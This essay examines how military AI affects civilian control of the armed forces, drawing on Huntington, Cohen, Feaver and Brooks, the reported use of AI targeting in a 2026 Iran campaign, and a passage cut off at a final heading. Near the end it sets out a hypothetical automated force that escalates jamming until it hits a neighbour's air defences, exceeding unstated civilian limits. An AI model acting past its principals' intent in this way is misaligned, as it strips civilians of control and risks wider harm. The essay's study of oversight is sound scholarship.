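# How AI changes civilian control of the military

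## What civilian control of the military means

Civilian control of the military is the rule that civilian authorities set the goals of military force and may decide any military question they choose. In a democracy, those authorities are elected politicians and the people they appoint. Officers advise them and then carry out their decisions, including ones the officers think unwise.

Armed forces now use artificial intelligence to sort intelligence, suggest targets, steer weapons and draft plans, and they buy much of it from a few private companies. Scholars, officers and officials disagree about how this affects civilian control. Some expect civilians to lose control over decisions, some expect them to gain more, and others focus on the engineers and suppliers who determine part of how a system behaves before anyone gives an order. Nearly all of them use concepts that political scientists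 developed between the 1950s and the early 2000s for armies in which people gave the advice and carried out the orders.

### The basic problem

A state keeps an army because it fears other armies. An army strong enough to defeat them is also strong enough to take over the state, or to ignore what the government wants without going that far. The political scientist Peter Feaver described the task of civilian control as reconciling a military strong enough to do anything civilians ask with a military subordinate enough to do only what they authorize. In *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners*, Blankshain (2020) describes a range of possible failures, from an army so weak that it collapses in battle to one that overthrows the government. In between are armies that drain a country of its wealth, drag it into wars its people do not want, or quietly pursue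 their own interests.

Nobody seriously expects a coup in the United States. *The Officer and Society* (Swain and Pierce, 2017), written for American officers, quotes the historian Russell Weigley, who saw the modern danger as disproportionate military influence on policy, which officers gain through their place in the bureaucracy and their claim to special expertise. Another historian, Richard Kohn, listed ways they use it: officers can frame the alternatives, tailor their advice, predict nasty consequences, leak to the press, turn to friends in Congress, or carry out an order in a way that defeats its purpose. None of this is plainly illegal, and much of it works because officers know things that civilians do not.

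Obedience alone is a poor test of civilian control. According to Lindsay Cohn's summary of the literature, cited by Blankshain, scholars broadly agree that civilians need the institutions and authority to give orders, that they must be free of undue influence while forming those orders, and that officers must then obey. Undue influence is the hardest part to detect, since a minister can follow slanted advice for years without noticing.

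Civilians have the last word even when officers know more. In 2022 eight former US defense secretaries and five former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest military post, wrote in an open letter that civilians have "the right to be wrong" (War on the Rocks, *To Support and Defend*). Civilians may insist on a policy that turns out to be a mistake, even when others warned them. Officers must carry out a legal order even if they doubt it is wise, and must refuse an illegal one, because they swear their oath to the Constitution and not to any person. The case for civilian control therefore depends on voters being able to remove the civilians in charge, not on those civilians having better judgment.

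### Huntington's bargain

The political scientist Samuel Huntington gave the most influential account of how civilians can secure the military's obedience. His book *The Soldier and the State* (1957) calls the method objective control, and most later writers on the subject start by agreeing or disagreeing with it. Risa Brooks reconstructs the steps of his argument in *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020).

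Huntington's argument begins with a skill that officers have and civilians lack, the "management of violence", by which he meant planning and directing large-scale armed force. He regarded officers as members of a profession. They share specialized knowledge, set their own standards of entry, enforce their own ethic, and owe a duty to the society that depends on them for its safety.

Huntington thought that military skill is distinct and so deserves its own sphere. Civilians decide whether to use force and for what purpose, and they set policy and grand strategy. Officers plan and run the operations. He thought civilians should stay out of operations and tactics because interfering in them erodes the professionalism this arrangement depends on.

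In exchange, officers keep out of politics. Huntington wanted a military that was "politically sterile and neutral", which meant that officers should not campaign in public for policies they favored or let political considerations into their analysis of military problems.

Huntington expects obedience to follow because officers who owe their standing to their skill have no stake in which party governs. They will serve, in his words, "any civilian group which secures legitimate authority within the state." The arrangement is attractive because the same autonomy that keeps the army out of politics is supposed to make it better at fighting. *The Soldier and the State*, a Classics of Strategy essay on Huntington's book of the same name, describes the arrangement as a bargain and notes that the US military has made it central to the education of its officers.

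Huntington made an exception to the military's duty to obey. He wrote that professional standards justify disobeying a statesman's order if it is absurd by those standards, strictly military and without political implications. Hardly any real order would meet these conditions. Still, the exception lets officers invoke their autonomy against civilians, which is hard to reconcile with his own theory and with a rule that civilians may decide any military question they choose.

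Huntington contrasted objective control with subjective control, in which civilians secure obedience by making the military share the outlook of one party, class or institution. The largest current example is the Chinese Communist Party's hold over its army. Huntington thought subjective control weakened fighting power because it forces officers to defer to civilians on military matters. Subjective control also has milder forms. Kasurak (2020), in *Huntington in Canada*, describes it as making the military in the image of society and argues that it prevailed in Canada, where the armed forces have pressed for objective control since 1963 and politicians have mostly paid little attention.

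In the first two months of his second term, in 2025, President Donald Trump fired the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the head of the Coast Guard and the top uniformed lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, among others. Rosa Brooks (2025) writes in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy* that he replaced them with people he deemed more loyal to his ideological agenda, and concludes that the civilians are "most assuredly controlling the military". Their method of control is closer to Huntington's subjective control than to the objective control he recommended.

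Huntington's theory fits the history of the Cold War poorly. He predicted that the United States could not maintain the forces it needed against the Soviet Union unless its liberal society became more conservative. As Classics of Strategy recounts, Feaver later found that American society had almost certainly grown more individualistic, that civilians had habitually intruded into military affairs, and that the officer corps had become more politicized. The United States came through the Cold War anyway. Objective control might still have served the country better, but the country evidently managed without it.

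### The unequal dialogue

Critics challenged the boundary between the civilian and military spheres early on. The sociologist Morris Janowitz, in *The Professional Soldier* (1960), considered military decisions inherently political and wanted civilians and officers to make them together. Eliot Cohen's *Supreme Command* (2002) drew on wartime history to challenge the boundary further. Cohen, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, called the prevailing view the "normal" theory, in which civilians choose the goals of a war and then stand aside. The four wartime leaders he studied, Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion, did not stand aside.

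Cohen called what they practiced the unequal dialogue. Both sides repeatedly state their views bluntly, sometimes offensively, but the civilian's final authority is "unambiguous and unquestioned", in the definition that Swain and Pierce quote. The civilian can ask about any subject, including tactics. Martin (2002) reported that Cohen, presenting the book at Harvard, insisted that none of this was about bullying or intimidation.

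Lincoln is the clearest case. He sent his generals constant questions and suggestions but seldom a direct order, according to *Fighting Men*, a review of the book in The National Interest. His few orders left no room for evasion. On March 3, 1865, he forbade Ulysses Grant to confer with Robert E. Lee about anything except the surrender of Lee's army or some minor, purely military matter, and reserved every political question to himself. Churchill's motto was "It is always right to probe." *Supreme Command*, a review in the Claremont Review of Books, stresses that these leaders studied war closely enough to ask uncomfortable questions, and tolerated and even promoted officers who disagreed with them.

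Two reasons favor Cohen's view over a fixed division of labor. First, a war changes as the enemy reacts, so a choice that looked purely military may later determine which political aims are still achievable. Second, military plans contain political assumptions. General Richard Myers, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, recalled that assumptions were the most critical elements of any operational plan, and that many of them were political or geopolitical. A defense secretary could often judge these better than the commander who wrote the plan, if he knew they were there.

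Cohen's evidence is limited because he picked leaders whose interventions turned out well. Blankshain points out that these cases cannot prove that objective control always harms an army. They do show that civilian intrusion need not harm one. The dialogue is also demanding for civilians, who have to learn enough to know which questions to ask, and Lincoln and Churchill are a high standard for ordinary ministers.

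### When officers obey and civilians still lack control

Risa Brooks criticizes the norms that officers have drawn from Huntington. Her most useful distinction is between civilian authority and civilian control. Civilians have authority when they give orders and officers comply. Control, in her fuller sense, also requires that the military's actions advance the civilians' political goals. Civilians can hardly ensure that if they neither see what the military is doing nor talk with officers while they are still forming those goals.

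She argues that Huntington's norms turn advice into a transaction. Civilians give officers an objective, officers return with options, and the cycle repeats if the civilians dislike them. General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, explained in 2015 why this so often goes wrong. Officers spend decades learning to start from a clear objective. They draw up high-, medium- and low-risk courses of action and choose the middle one. Elected officials instead ask what options they have and work back to an objective. Officers who expect a clear objective first may then see this approach as a failure of leadership.

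The same norms make civilian oversight look like interference. During his first term Trump loosened the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, Somalia and Yemen or let commanders set them, and he said he was leaving the military alone to do its job. In October 2017 the command in Afghanistan began withholding its figures on the casualties and effectiveness of the Afghan security forces. In April 2019 it stopped its regular district-by-district assessments of how many people lived under Taliban control. No one disobeyed an order, but the public lost much of its means of judging the war. Brooks suspects that the secrecy also hid how far the war had departed from the president's own wish to reduce the American role.

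She also sees a problem with the ban on politics, because an officer who believes that professionals are apolitical by definition may fail to notice when his own conduct is political. In surveys of veterans who had served at high levels, the share who said that resigning in protest was a proper response to an "unwise" order rose from 28 percent in the late 1990s to 63 percent by 2013. Yet a general who resigns publicly makes the decision he objects to politically harder, which narrows the civilians' choice. The ban also harms strategy. General Stanley McChrystal, who pressed President Barack Obama for more troops in Afghanistan in 2009, later said that the war was the civilians' responsibility and that he, as a "technician", had needed the troops for his operational objectives. When the work is divided that way, nobody in particular is responsible for connecting the fighting to its purpose.

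It is unclear how much of this is Huntington's fault. Brooks acknowledges that his norms only magnify a desire for autonomy that military organizations already have, and that Trump may have delegated so freely to please the troops. Her claim that civilians can command the military without controlling it is stronger, and it does not depend on Huntington's influence. Her later article, *Civil–Military Relations in Democracy*, cites Anit Mukherjee's research on India, where civil servants are firmly in charge of the armed forces. Many of them discount what officers tell them, and procurement, operations and defense planning have suffered as a result. India lacks the routine exchange through which civilians learn what their forces can do, and its problem is hardly that officers have too much autonomy.

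### Delegation, shirking and monitoring

Huntington relied on what officers believe about their profession. Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) focuses instead on what they expect to happen to them if they disobey. Feaver borrowed an idea from economics, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent who usually knows more about it. Civilians are the principal and the military is the agent. Both want the country to be safe, but they may disagree about how to keep it safe, and civilians cannot see everything officers do.

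An officer in this position can work or shirk. Working means diligently doing what the civilians asked, in the way they asked, without weakening their right to decide. Shirking is any departure from that, so even a diligent general is shirking, in Feaver's sense, if he pursues a policy the president has rejected. The civilians choose how closely to watch. According to Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*, the more burdensome monitoring is, the less intrusive it is likely to be. If the civilians catch an officer shirking, they must decide whether to punish him. The officer's decision to obey depends on how likely he thinks he is to be caught and punished. Feaver also modeled this exchange as a formal game.

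Punishment for insubordination is much less certain than the chain of command implies. In *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, Bessner and Lorber (2012) examined two cases in which they saw little doubt that insubordination had occurred. Douglas MacArthur defied President Harry Truman during the Korean War, and Truman fired him. Colin Powell blocked President Bill Clinton's plan to let gay Americans serve openly in 1992 and 1993, but served out his term as chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

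Close monitoring takes effort, and it can also limit the advice civilians receive. In an earlier study of the planning for Iraq after the 2003 invasion, which Blankshain summarizes, Risa Brooks found that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's side clearly dominated a military that disagreed with him on much else. Its oversight kept officers in line but also cut discussion short and narrowed the range of views that reached the people in charge. Feaver's theory and Cohen's are in tension here, because officers who expect punishment may stop volunteering bad news. Cohn's list of what strengthens control draws on all the camps: institutions that support civilian authority, civilians who are competent and confident in defense policy, a military culture of subordination, effective monitoring and punishment, and no great gap between what civilians and the military want.

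### Who the civilians are

The word "principal", in the singular, makes the American system sound simpler than it is. Operational orders run from the president to the secretary of defense and then to the combatant commanders, the officers who direct forces in the field. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs advises but commands no one in this chain. (Since September 2025 the administration has called the Department of Defense the Department of War; "the Pentagon" refers to both.) The law requires a secretary "appointed from civilian life". When Trump, as president-elect, chose the retired general James Mattis for the post, the law barred senior officers from it until they had been retired for at least seven years. Friend notes in *Mightier Than the Sword* that no president had asked Congress for an exception in more than six decades.

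Congress declares war, raises and funds the forces, and makes the rules that govern them. The Constitution forbids it to fund an army for more than two years at a time. The Senate confirms senior civilian appointees and the promotion of officers to the rank of major, or its naval equivalent, and above. Congressional committees can compel officers and officials to testify. Courts act as a check when someone brings a case. The former secretaries and chairmen who signed the 2022 letter say the military must refuse to carry out an order that a court has ruled illegal.

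The president and Congress can want different things from the military. Presidents control strategy and the rules of engagement, while Congress controls the size, equipment and organization of the forces. The scholar Mackubin Owens observed that when the two branches disagree, officers tend to side with whichever is closer to their own view, though they never directly disobey the commander in chief. Officers have an opportunity to side with Congress because the Senate, by custom, has nominees for the top posts promise in writing to give Congress their personal opinion when asked, even if it conflicts with the president's policy. Deborah Avant compared the United States with Britain and found that divisions among civilians can make a military less responsive to civilian pressure to adapt.

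Huntington (1956), in *Civilian Control and the Constitution*, argued that the American Constitution now obstructs civilian control because its framers provided for it in the only form known in the eighteenth century. The signatories of the 2022 letter treat the Constitution's division of powers as the proper form of civilian control. On either view, requiring officers to obey civilians does not settle whose wishes they should follow when the president wants a weapon or program and Congress wants to limit it.

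### The kinds of AI at issue

Rosa Brooks doubts that the military is still the main institution able to coerce a society on a large scale, and she counts artificial intelligence among the newer means of coercion available to other states, private groups and powerful individuals. Armed forces themselves use a few broad kinds of AI, which differ in the point at which a person decides. A decision-support system is software that sorts information or recommends actions, for example by ranking possible targets or comparing plans, while a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision, so people make the important choices earlier, when they design, approve and deploy it. A general-purpose language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text that can summarize reports, write computer code, answer questions and, with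 access to other software, carry out multi-step tasks. Companies build these models mainly for civilian customers and sell them to armed forces under contract, often with a usage policy that lists prohibited uses. The three kinds of AI overlap in practice. A language model can be the core of a decision-support system, and the targets that system recommends can go to an autonomous weapon.

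## The view that reliance on algorithms weakens civilian control

Decision-support systems leave a person formally in charge, so policymakers have scrutinized them less than autonomous weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action for commanders. Some writers fear that civilians can lose control of a military that relies on such software even if every officer obeys every order.

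No single author makes the whole case, which combines four claims from several authors: officers lose the expertise that justified their autonomy, civilians lose access to the reasons behind military advice, software removes options before any civilian sees them, and the pace of operations leaves less time for political direction. The first claim matters mainly to people who accept Huntington's model, but the other three would trouble Cohen just as much.

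### Borrowed expertise

Huntington's bargain gives officers autonomy because they have a skill that civilians lack. If software finds the targets, matches weapons to them and compares the plans, an officer who merely passes on its output has no stronger claim to autonomy than a civilian who reads it.

In a 2018 War on the Rocks article, *Technology and Future War Will Test U.S. Civil-Military Relations*, Risa Brooks wrote that distinctively military expertise may shrink as the armed forces work more closely with commercial technology firms. She expected some officers to resist by shirking or even by mobilizing politically to defend their profession. She cited General Matthew Ridgway as a precedent. In the 1950s he campaigned against President Dwight Eisenhower's strategy of massive retaliation, the threat to answer aggression with nuclear weapons. Ridgway feared the strategy would end the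 military's exclusive hold over the conduct of war.

According to *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*, an article in the Australian Army Journal, society grants officers autonomy and trust on condition that they stay competent, but officers who depend too heavily on AI-generated solutions may lose the ability to analyze problems themselves. The article nevertheless concludes that AI adds to the skills officers need without replacing the old ones. For example, Australian artillery units save time by letting computers generate firing data, but require an independent manual check against maps before anyone fires. This safeguard works because gunners can still do the calculation, whereas nobody could rework by hand an algorithm's ranking that draws on thousands of images and intercepts.

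If officers lose their expertise, it follows logically that the bargain fails, because competence is what they offer in exchange for autonomy. Whether officers are losing competence is an empirical question, and so is whether civilian control would suffer if the bargain failed. The United States got through the Cold War without keeping to Huntington's terms, and civilians who no longer believed in a separate military sphere might ask more questions, as Cohen wanted.

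### Advice that civilians cannot question

Cohen's unequal dialogue depends on civilians asking officers to explain their advice. Risa Brooks illustrates how AI could make this harder with a 2016 game of Go between Google's program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. One of AlphaGo's moves was so hard to explain that Lee left the room to think about it, and AlphaGo won the game. A general might one day bring the president a recommendation that is just as hard to explain. Brooks thinks that civilians may then discount military advice or consult AI systems of their own. She also expects the technology to widen the gap between what officers know and what civilians know. That would give officers more opportunities to shirk and civilians more reason to suspect them of using AI as an excuse.

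Echevarria (2020), in *The New Unequal Dialogue*, expects the opposite problem, that civilians will find military advice too hard to refuse. Such advice has always been opinion, however seasoned. In 2003 the Army's chief of staff, Eric Shinseki, told a Senate committee that stabilizing Iraq would take "several hundred thousand soldiers." Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and his deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, dismissed the figure as "wildly off the mark." They could do so easily because Shinseki had only his experience to support it. Echevarria asks readers to imagine similar advice backed by software that has analyzed a huge number of past campaigns and has a good record of prediction. Obama would have found McChrystal's request for more troops in Afghanistan even harder to resist if it had come with such backing.

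Civilians would keep the legal authority to make the final decision, but they would gain little by using it, especially since Americans tend to trust their officers far more than their politicians. Echevarria calls the result "de facto" military supremacy. He admits that he is speculating and is not sure the outcome would be bad. He suggests discussing whether a more equal dialogue between civilians and officers might benefit the country.

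His argument that AI makes officers more expert seems to contradict the claim about lost expertise, but both could happen together. Civilians may trust an officer's expertise more even as he understands less of what he recommends. A minister would then be deferring to a judgment that nobody in the room could defend, which is worse for civilian control than an ignorant officer whom nobody believes.

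Human advice can be opaque too. War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, quotes the decision theorist Herbert Simon, who described intuition as fast problem-solving whose reasoning the expert cannot explain in detail. A general's hunch fits that description, but a minister can still ask the general what he is assuming, what would change his mind and how his earlier hunches turned out. A language model will also give reasons when asked, but those reasons may not describe the process that produced its answer.

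A dialogue about reasons requires reasons almost by definition, but how far AI reduces the reasons available depends on the system and on how well the officer presenting its output understands it. It is also unclear whether civilians would respond with Brooks's suspicion or Echevarria's deference. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) notes that behavioral research on such deference in military settings is limited.

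### Options that disappear early

In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano (2026) apply the argument to the stage before anyone gives advice. They describe the AI systems on Pentagon networks as increasingly "epistemic actors," meaning that the systems help determine which data count, which patterns get priority and which options reach a commander. The commander then sees only the information that the software has filtered and prioritized. A Royal Australian Air Force teaching page warns that AI can "quietly shrink command choice" in this way, and that leaders may approve outcomes they never truly examined.

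Both works focus on commanders, but the argument extends easily to civilians. A defense secretary chooses from the options a commander passes on, so he also loses any option that the software removed. Whether software removes options that a civilian would have wanted is an empirical question, and neither work gives an example of this happening.

Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, treats the same mechanism largely as a military advantage. A force can limit an enemy's responses and "compress opportunities for political intervention" by filtering information, sequencing options and speeding up commitment. She does not specify whose politicians would lose those opportunities, and they could include the leaders of the country using the system as well as the enemy's. She proposes building human authority into the whole process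 of forming a decision, because a single approval at the end comes too late to shape it.

### Less time for political direction

The American air campaign against Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, provided figures for the argument about speed. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through the Maven Smart System, a Palantir software platform that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staffs select targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* cites a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces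 in the region, said that work that once took hours or days now took seconds.

Civilians normally direct a military campaign by setting its purpose, the rules of engagement and the kinds of target that are off limits. They aren't expected to review every target. If forces strike a thousand targets a day, a defense secretary would need almost 17 hours to spend one minute on each. But if one of the rules is wrong and the secretary learns of the mistake from the first full daily report, his forces will already have struck a thousand targets under the faulty rule.

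Bombs hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab on the first day of the campaign and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a New York Times report that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. Senators asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether AI had helped select the targets. Officials had not confirmed that it had when Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) appeared in March. Whether or not software played a part in the strike, the senators could ask only afterward. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still urging Congress to question Pentagon officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm.

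Faster operations leave less time for each decision, but they do not necessarily reduce political direction, because a president can order his forces to slow down. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory, and that the targeting systems did not address whether more strikes would bring strategic success. By his account, the civilians wanted the speed and made an error of judgment. They would have lost control only if they had wanted to slow the campaign and could not, for instance because officers told them that any pause would give the enemy an advantage.

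### One strike option, from sensor to secretary

A hypothetical example shows how the problems combine. A government wants to stop missile attacks on merchant ships without widening the war, so it asks its military for options.

Satellites, drones and intercepted signals produce more material than any staff can read, so software might mark, for example, 400 sites as probably connected to the enemy's missile force. Analysts would once have argued over the doubtful sites, and an official from the secretary's office could have asked them what counts as a connection. Engineers and officers now settle that question in advance, when they train the software and choose how confident it must be before it marks a site, and the official sees only the marked sites on a map.

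The software ranks the sites by military value and passes on the top 60. A small coastal battery ranks 75th. Destroying only the battery would have sent a limited warning, which might have suited the government best, but nobody programmed the software to take that into account. Civilians lose the most control at this step. If an analyst had cut the battery, the official could have asked her what she had left out and why, but when the software cuts it, the staff may not know that it was ever a candidate.

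Officers then turn the 60 targets into three plans. A language model may write the first draft, which the officers check for errors and legal problems. When staffs wrote such plans from scratch, they often argued, and a good official could learn a great deal from the arguments because they exposed each side's assumptions. Officers who edit a finished draft may find less to argue about.

The commander recommends the middle plan, and the secretary has an hour to decide. The secretary can still refuse, ask about the legal basis and the expected deaths, or demand something smaller. But if he asks why an air-defense headquarters ranks so high when the government wants to avoid a wider war, the commander can give him its score but not the considerations that produced it, and finding someone who can explain them would take more than an hour.

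The secretary may still legally ask any question, but he has lost the people who could have answered and the time to look for them. But the example assumes that no civilian helped choose the ranking criteria and that the software kept no record of what it dropped. If civilians had been involved earlier and there were a usable record, he would be able to ask about the battery.

Real systems probably give people more chances to intervene than this. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defense institute RUSI, explains that algorithms do not turn raw data into a finished, approved target. Maven offers tools for particular tasks in targeting, such as combining intelligence or identifying objects, and people work between them. RUSI still sees a risk that technology will drive human decisions when people and machines depend on each other but work at different speeds.

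### Human staffs filter too

Officers framed the alternatives for civilians, as Kohn noted, long before they had software. Planners also often oversimplify complex situations to make them clear, according to *Beyond Linear Planning*, from Marine Corps University. No defense secretary has ever seen everything, so the fair comparison is between a staff that uses AI and one that doesn't.

If every headquarters uses the same software to filter options, they may all leave out the same things. Human staffs mostly avoid this problem because the American services are rivals and, as Echevarria notes, hardly speak with one voice, so a secretary can learn from the Navy what the Air Force left out. But engineers can make a program record every option it drops and rerun the ranking with different priorities in minutes, which no human staff can do. A secretary with access to such a record, and with aides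 who could read it, would know more about the filtering than his predecessors did.

AI might also produce too many options. Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, argues that the willingness to say no is now scarcer than time in a headquarters. If drafting a plan takes almost no time or effort, a secretary who dislikes three options can ask for ten more. He would still have to judge them, and ten polished plans would not help him much if they all relied on the same faulty assumption.

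Military leaders often answer the critics by saying that AI supports, rather than controls, the "kill chain," the steps from finding a target to striking it. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* reports their assurances that people will make the final decision on a strike. The critics can accept these assurances, because their complaint concerns what information reaches the person who decides and how long that person has to review it.

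### Lindsay's case for human judgment

Jon Lindsay, a former Navy intelligence officer who teaches at Georgia Tech, doubts that software can take over military judgment. In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. They use "prediction" in the statistical sense of filling in missing information, such as whether a blurry shape is a missile launcher. Judgment means deciding how much each possible outcome matters. A forecast can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella also depends on how much a person minds getting wet. Decisions need both prediction and judgment, so as AI makes prediction easier, the demand for judgment increases.

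They expect automation to succeed or fail according to how good the data are and how hard the judgment is:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as with targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

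In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) adds that good data and settled goals come from institutions. Businesses have common standards, enforceable contracts and millions of similar transactions to learn from. Wars are rare and differ from one another, and the enemy tries to be unpredictable. Lindsay revives the objections of David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from an advisory panel on President Ronald Reagan's missile defense program in the 1980s. Parnas argued that programmers would have to guess at the enemy's weapons and could never test the software under realistic conditions before its first use.

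Lindsay also argues that opacity makes machine learning a poor fit for military command. Machine learning suits tasks in which nobody needs a detailed explanation of the result, but commanders press their subordinates to justify what they propose, and a court-martial may later examine the decision. He borrows Cohen's phrase "unequal dialogue" for this exchange, though he applies it within the military. If he is right, the demand for reasons limits how far automation can go, but only while people keep making it, and commanders in a hurry may stop.

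Some recent evidence supports him. CSET's *Beyond Targeting*, a set of case studies from a Georgetown University research center, found that the main obstacle to useful decision-support software was access to data, much of which was stored in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. The Iran campaign is harder for him to explain. In 2023 he expected the most promising military uses of AI to be in areas such as logistics and administration, and he joked that war at machine speed would always be ten years away. Three years later, AI helped American planners strike a thousand targets in a day. After the first strikes, he wrote in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) that only decades of investment and experience had made this possible. That is consistent with his theory, since American targeting is a large bureaucracy with standard procedures. But his theory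 does not rule out much if it can explain both the absence of AI from combat and its use there.

His view of judgment is also out of date. He called it "a consummately human task," but current language models will readily weigh one outcome against another when asked. The better reason for leaving such choices to people is that voters can remove a president who chooses badly, but they cannot remove a model. This accountability to voters is also what justifies civilian control in general.

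Lindsay's argument is less reassuring for civilians than it first appears, because it leaves open whose judgment will matter more. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect much of it to shift to junior personnel, who must interpret the political situation and adjust the software in the field. In Feaver's terms, civilians would then have more agents to monitor, and many of those agents' choices would be technical settings that few civilians understand. But Goldfarb and Lindsay also note that when leaders can specify their judgment in advance, one decision can govern many cases, which gives an organization a reason to concentrate decisions at the top. A highly automated force might therefore follow civilians' wishes more closely than one that relies on thoughtful officers, if civilians helped write the rules.

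## The view that AI makes armed forces more obedient, and the danger some see in that

Automation might solve the problem Feaver described, of officers not doing what civilians asked. If civilians can write a rule once and machines apply it everywhere, carrying out a decision no longer depends on a general who may be reluctant. Few writers on civil–military relations have argued this at length, but it follows fairly directly from Feaver's theory. Other writers accept much of the argument and find it alarming, because an army that does whatever its commander orders will also carry out a coup if he orders one.

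### Software has no career

In Feaver's theory, officers shirk because they want something that civilians don't, such as a bigger budget for their service or a strategy they believe in. In a simplified version of his reasoning, an officer has a reason to shirk when

b > p × q × c

Here b is what he gains by departing from his instructions, p is the chance that civilians notice, q is the chance that they punish him if they notice, and c is what he loses if they punish him.

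AI could change both sides of this inequality. A drone or a targeting program doesn't seek promotion or protect its service's interests, so b disappears for any task that passes entirely from an officer to a machine. Software also doesn't lobby Congress or leak to reporters, which rules out several of the methods on Richard Kohn's list. For the officers who remain, p rises because engineers can make software record the data it received, the instruction it was following and each action it took. A defense secretary's staff can search those records without asking the command for a report. Easier monitoring should also lead civilians to watch more closely.

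Logs do little to change q, the chance that civilians punish an officer they catch shirking. Suppose an officer gains 2 by shirking and loses 10 if he is punished. If punishment always follows detection, he will obey once the chance of detection passes 20 percent, and good records could easily raise it that far. But if civilians punish only one in ten of the officers they catch, his expected loss is only 1 even when detection is certain, and he will still shirk. Colin Powell resisted President Clinton more or less in the open, so Clinton needed the political strength to punish a popular general, not a better record of what Powell was doing.

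Civilians could also use AI to test military plans. A small staff in the secretary's office could rerun a plan with fewer troops, list its political assumptions, or compare its forecasts with how earlier ones turned out. In the 1960s, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's Systems Analysis office used its own calculations to challenge the services' weapons requests, which many officers resented. AI would let a much smaller staff do that kind of scrutiny. It would also make Cohen's unequal dialogue depend less on having a leader like Lincoln or Churchill, since an ordinary minister could ask better questions. But the staff would still need the military's data, and a model given only what the Joint Staff releases will miss whatever the Joint Staff left out.

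### Following the words and missing the intent

Software without ambitions can still do something that civilians did not want. *Autonomy Without Alignment Is Fragility*, from the Walton College of Business, applies principal-agent theory to military supply lines under attack, with the Army as the principal and its autonomous vehicles as the agents. The Army cannot watch every decision as it happens, and a bad outcome does not prove that the decision was bad. The information gap that worried Feaver therefore remains even when the agent has no interests of its own, and such an agent can still shirk by his definition.

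A program built on a language model turns a general instruction into a series of steps, and at each step its reasoning can change how it interprets the instruction. Steps that are harmless individually can add up to something that nobody can undo. Meanwhile, the operators' information about what the program is doing may be an hour out of date.

Suppose the government in the earlier example, which wants to protect merchant ships without widening the war, orders an automated force to stop coastal missile crews from firing. The system jams the crews' radios, then a relay station, and then a regional network that a neighboring country also uses for its air defenses. Each step reduces launches and breaks no written rule. A human officer would probably have stopped before the last step, because she knew that ministers had spent the week reassuring the neighbor. Current language models can often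 infer such unstated limits, which older software could not do, but civilians cannot list in advance the cases in which the inference will fail.

Civilians may also change their minds after an operation has begun. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an autonomous military system may act where communications have failed, faster than a commander can intervene, and alongside the systems of allied forces. An officer who has lost contact with her commanders can guess that a ceasefire announced on the radio applies to her, but a machine will do so only if its designers anticipated that situation. If they didn't, the secretary will be unable to stop the machine and will learn what it did only later, from its log.

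### Close monitoring and initiative in the field

Even accurate, cheap monitoring has a drawback, because people who can see everything are tempted to direct everything. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, fear for mission command, in which a superior states the aim and leaves the method to the subordinate on the spot. The practice goes back to nineteenth-century Prussia, where Helmuth von Moltke gave commanders general directives instead of detailed orders because they were fighting over a vast battlefield, and encouraged them to think and act independently.

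Modern networks let headquarters see the battlefield again. Simonetti and Tripodi compare the old commander to a coach and the new one to a chess player who moves the pawns himself. If a squad and a national headquarters see the same picture, the headquarters may start giving the squad orders directly, and the commanders in between may lose their function. Simonetti and Tripodi expect political leaders to be tempted to do the same. These leaders might bypass the advice of qualified staff, or even choose a preventive war "not because they must but because they can."

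Those who see this danger reason from history and doctrine and do not measure any loss of initiative. The wartime leaders Cohen studied, including Lincoln, also looked closely into operations, and their armies did not suffer for it. But Lincoln's practice is a precedent for a secretary who reads a log and asks about it, not for one who uses the same connection to redirect a platoon.

The damage can occur even if the secretary never intervenes. A lieutenant who expects to have to justify every deviation by evening may stick to a plan she can see is failing. Rumsfeld's close oversight of the planning for Iraq had a similar effect on the advice he received. A force that has learned to wait for instructions will also do badly when an enemy jams its communications. Civilians who want obedience therefore have a practical reason not to interfere in some decisions, even if they can watch all of them.

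### Why coups have needed many people

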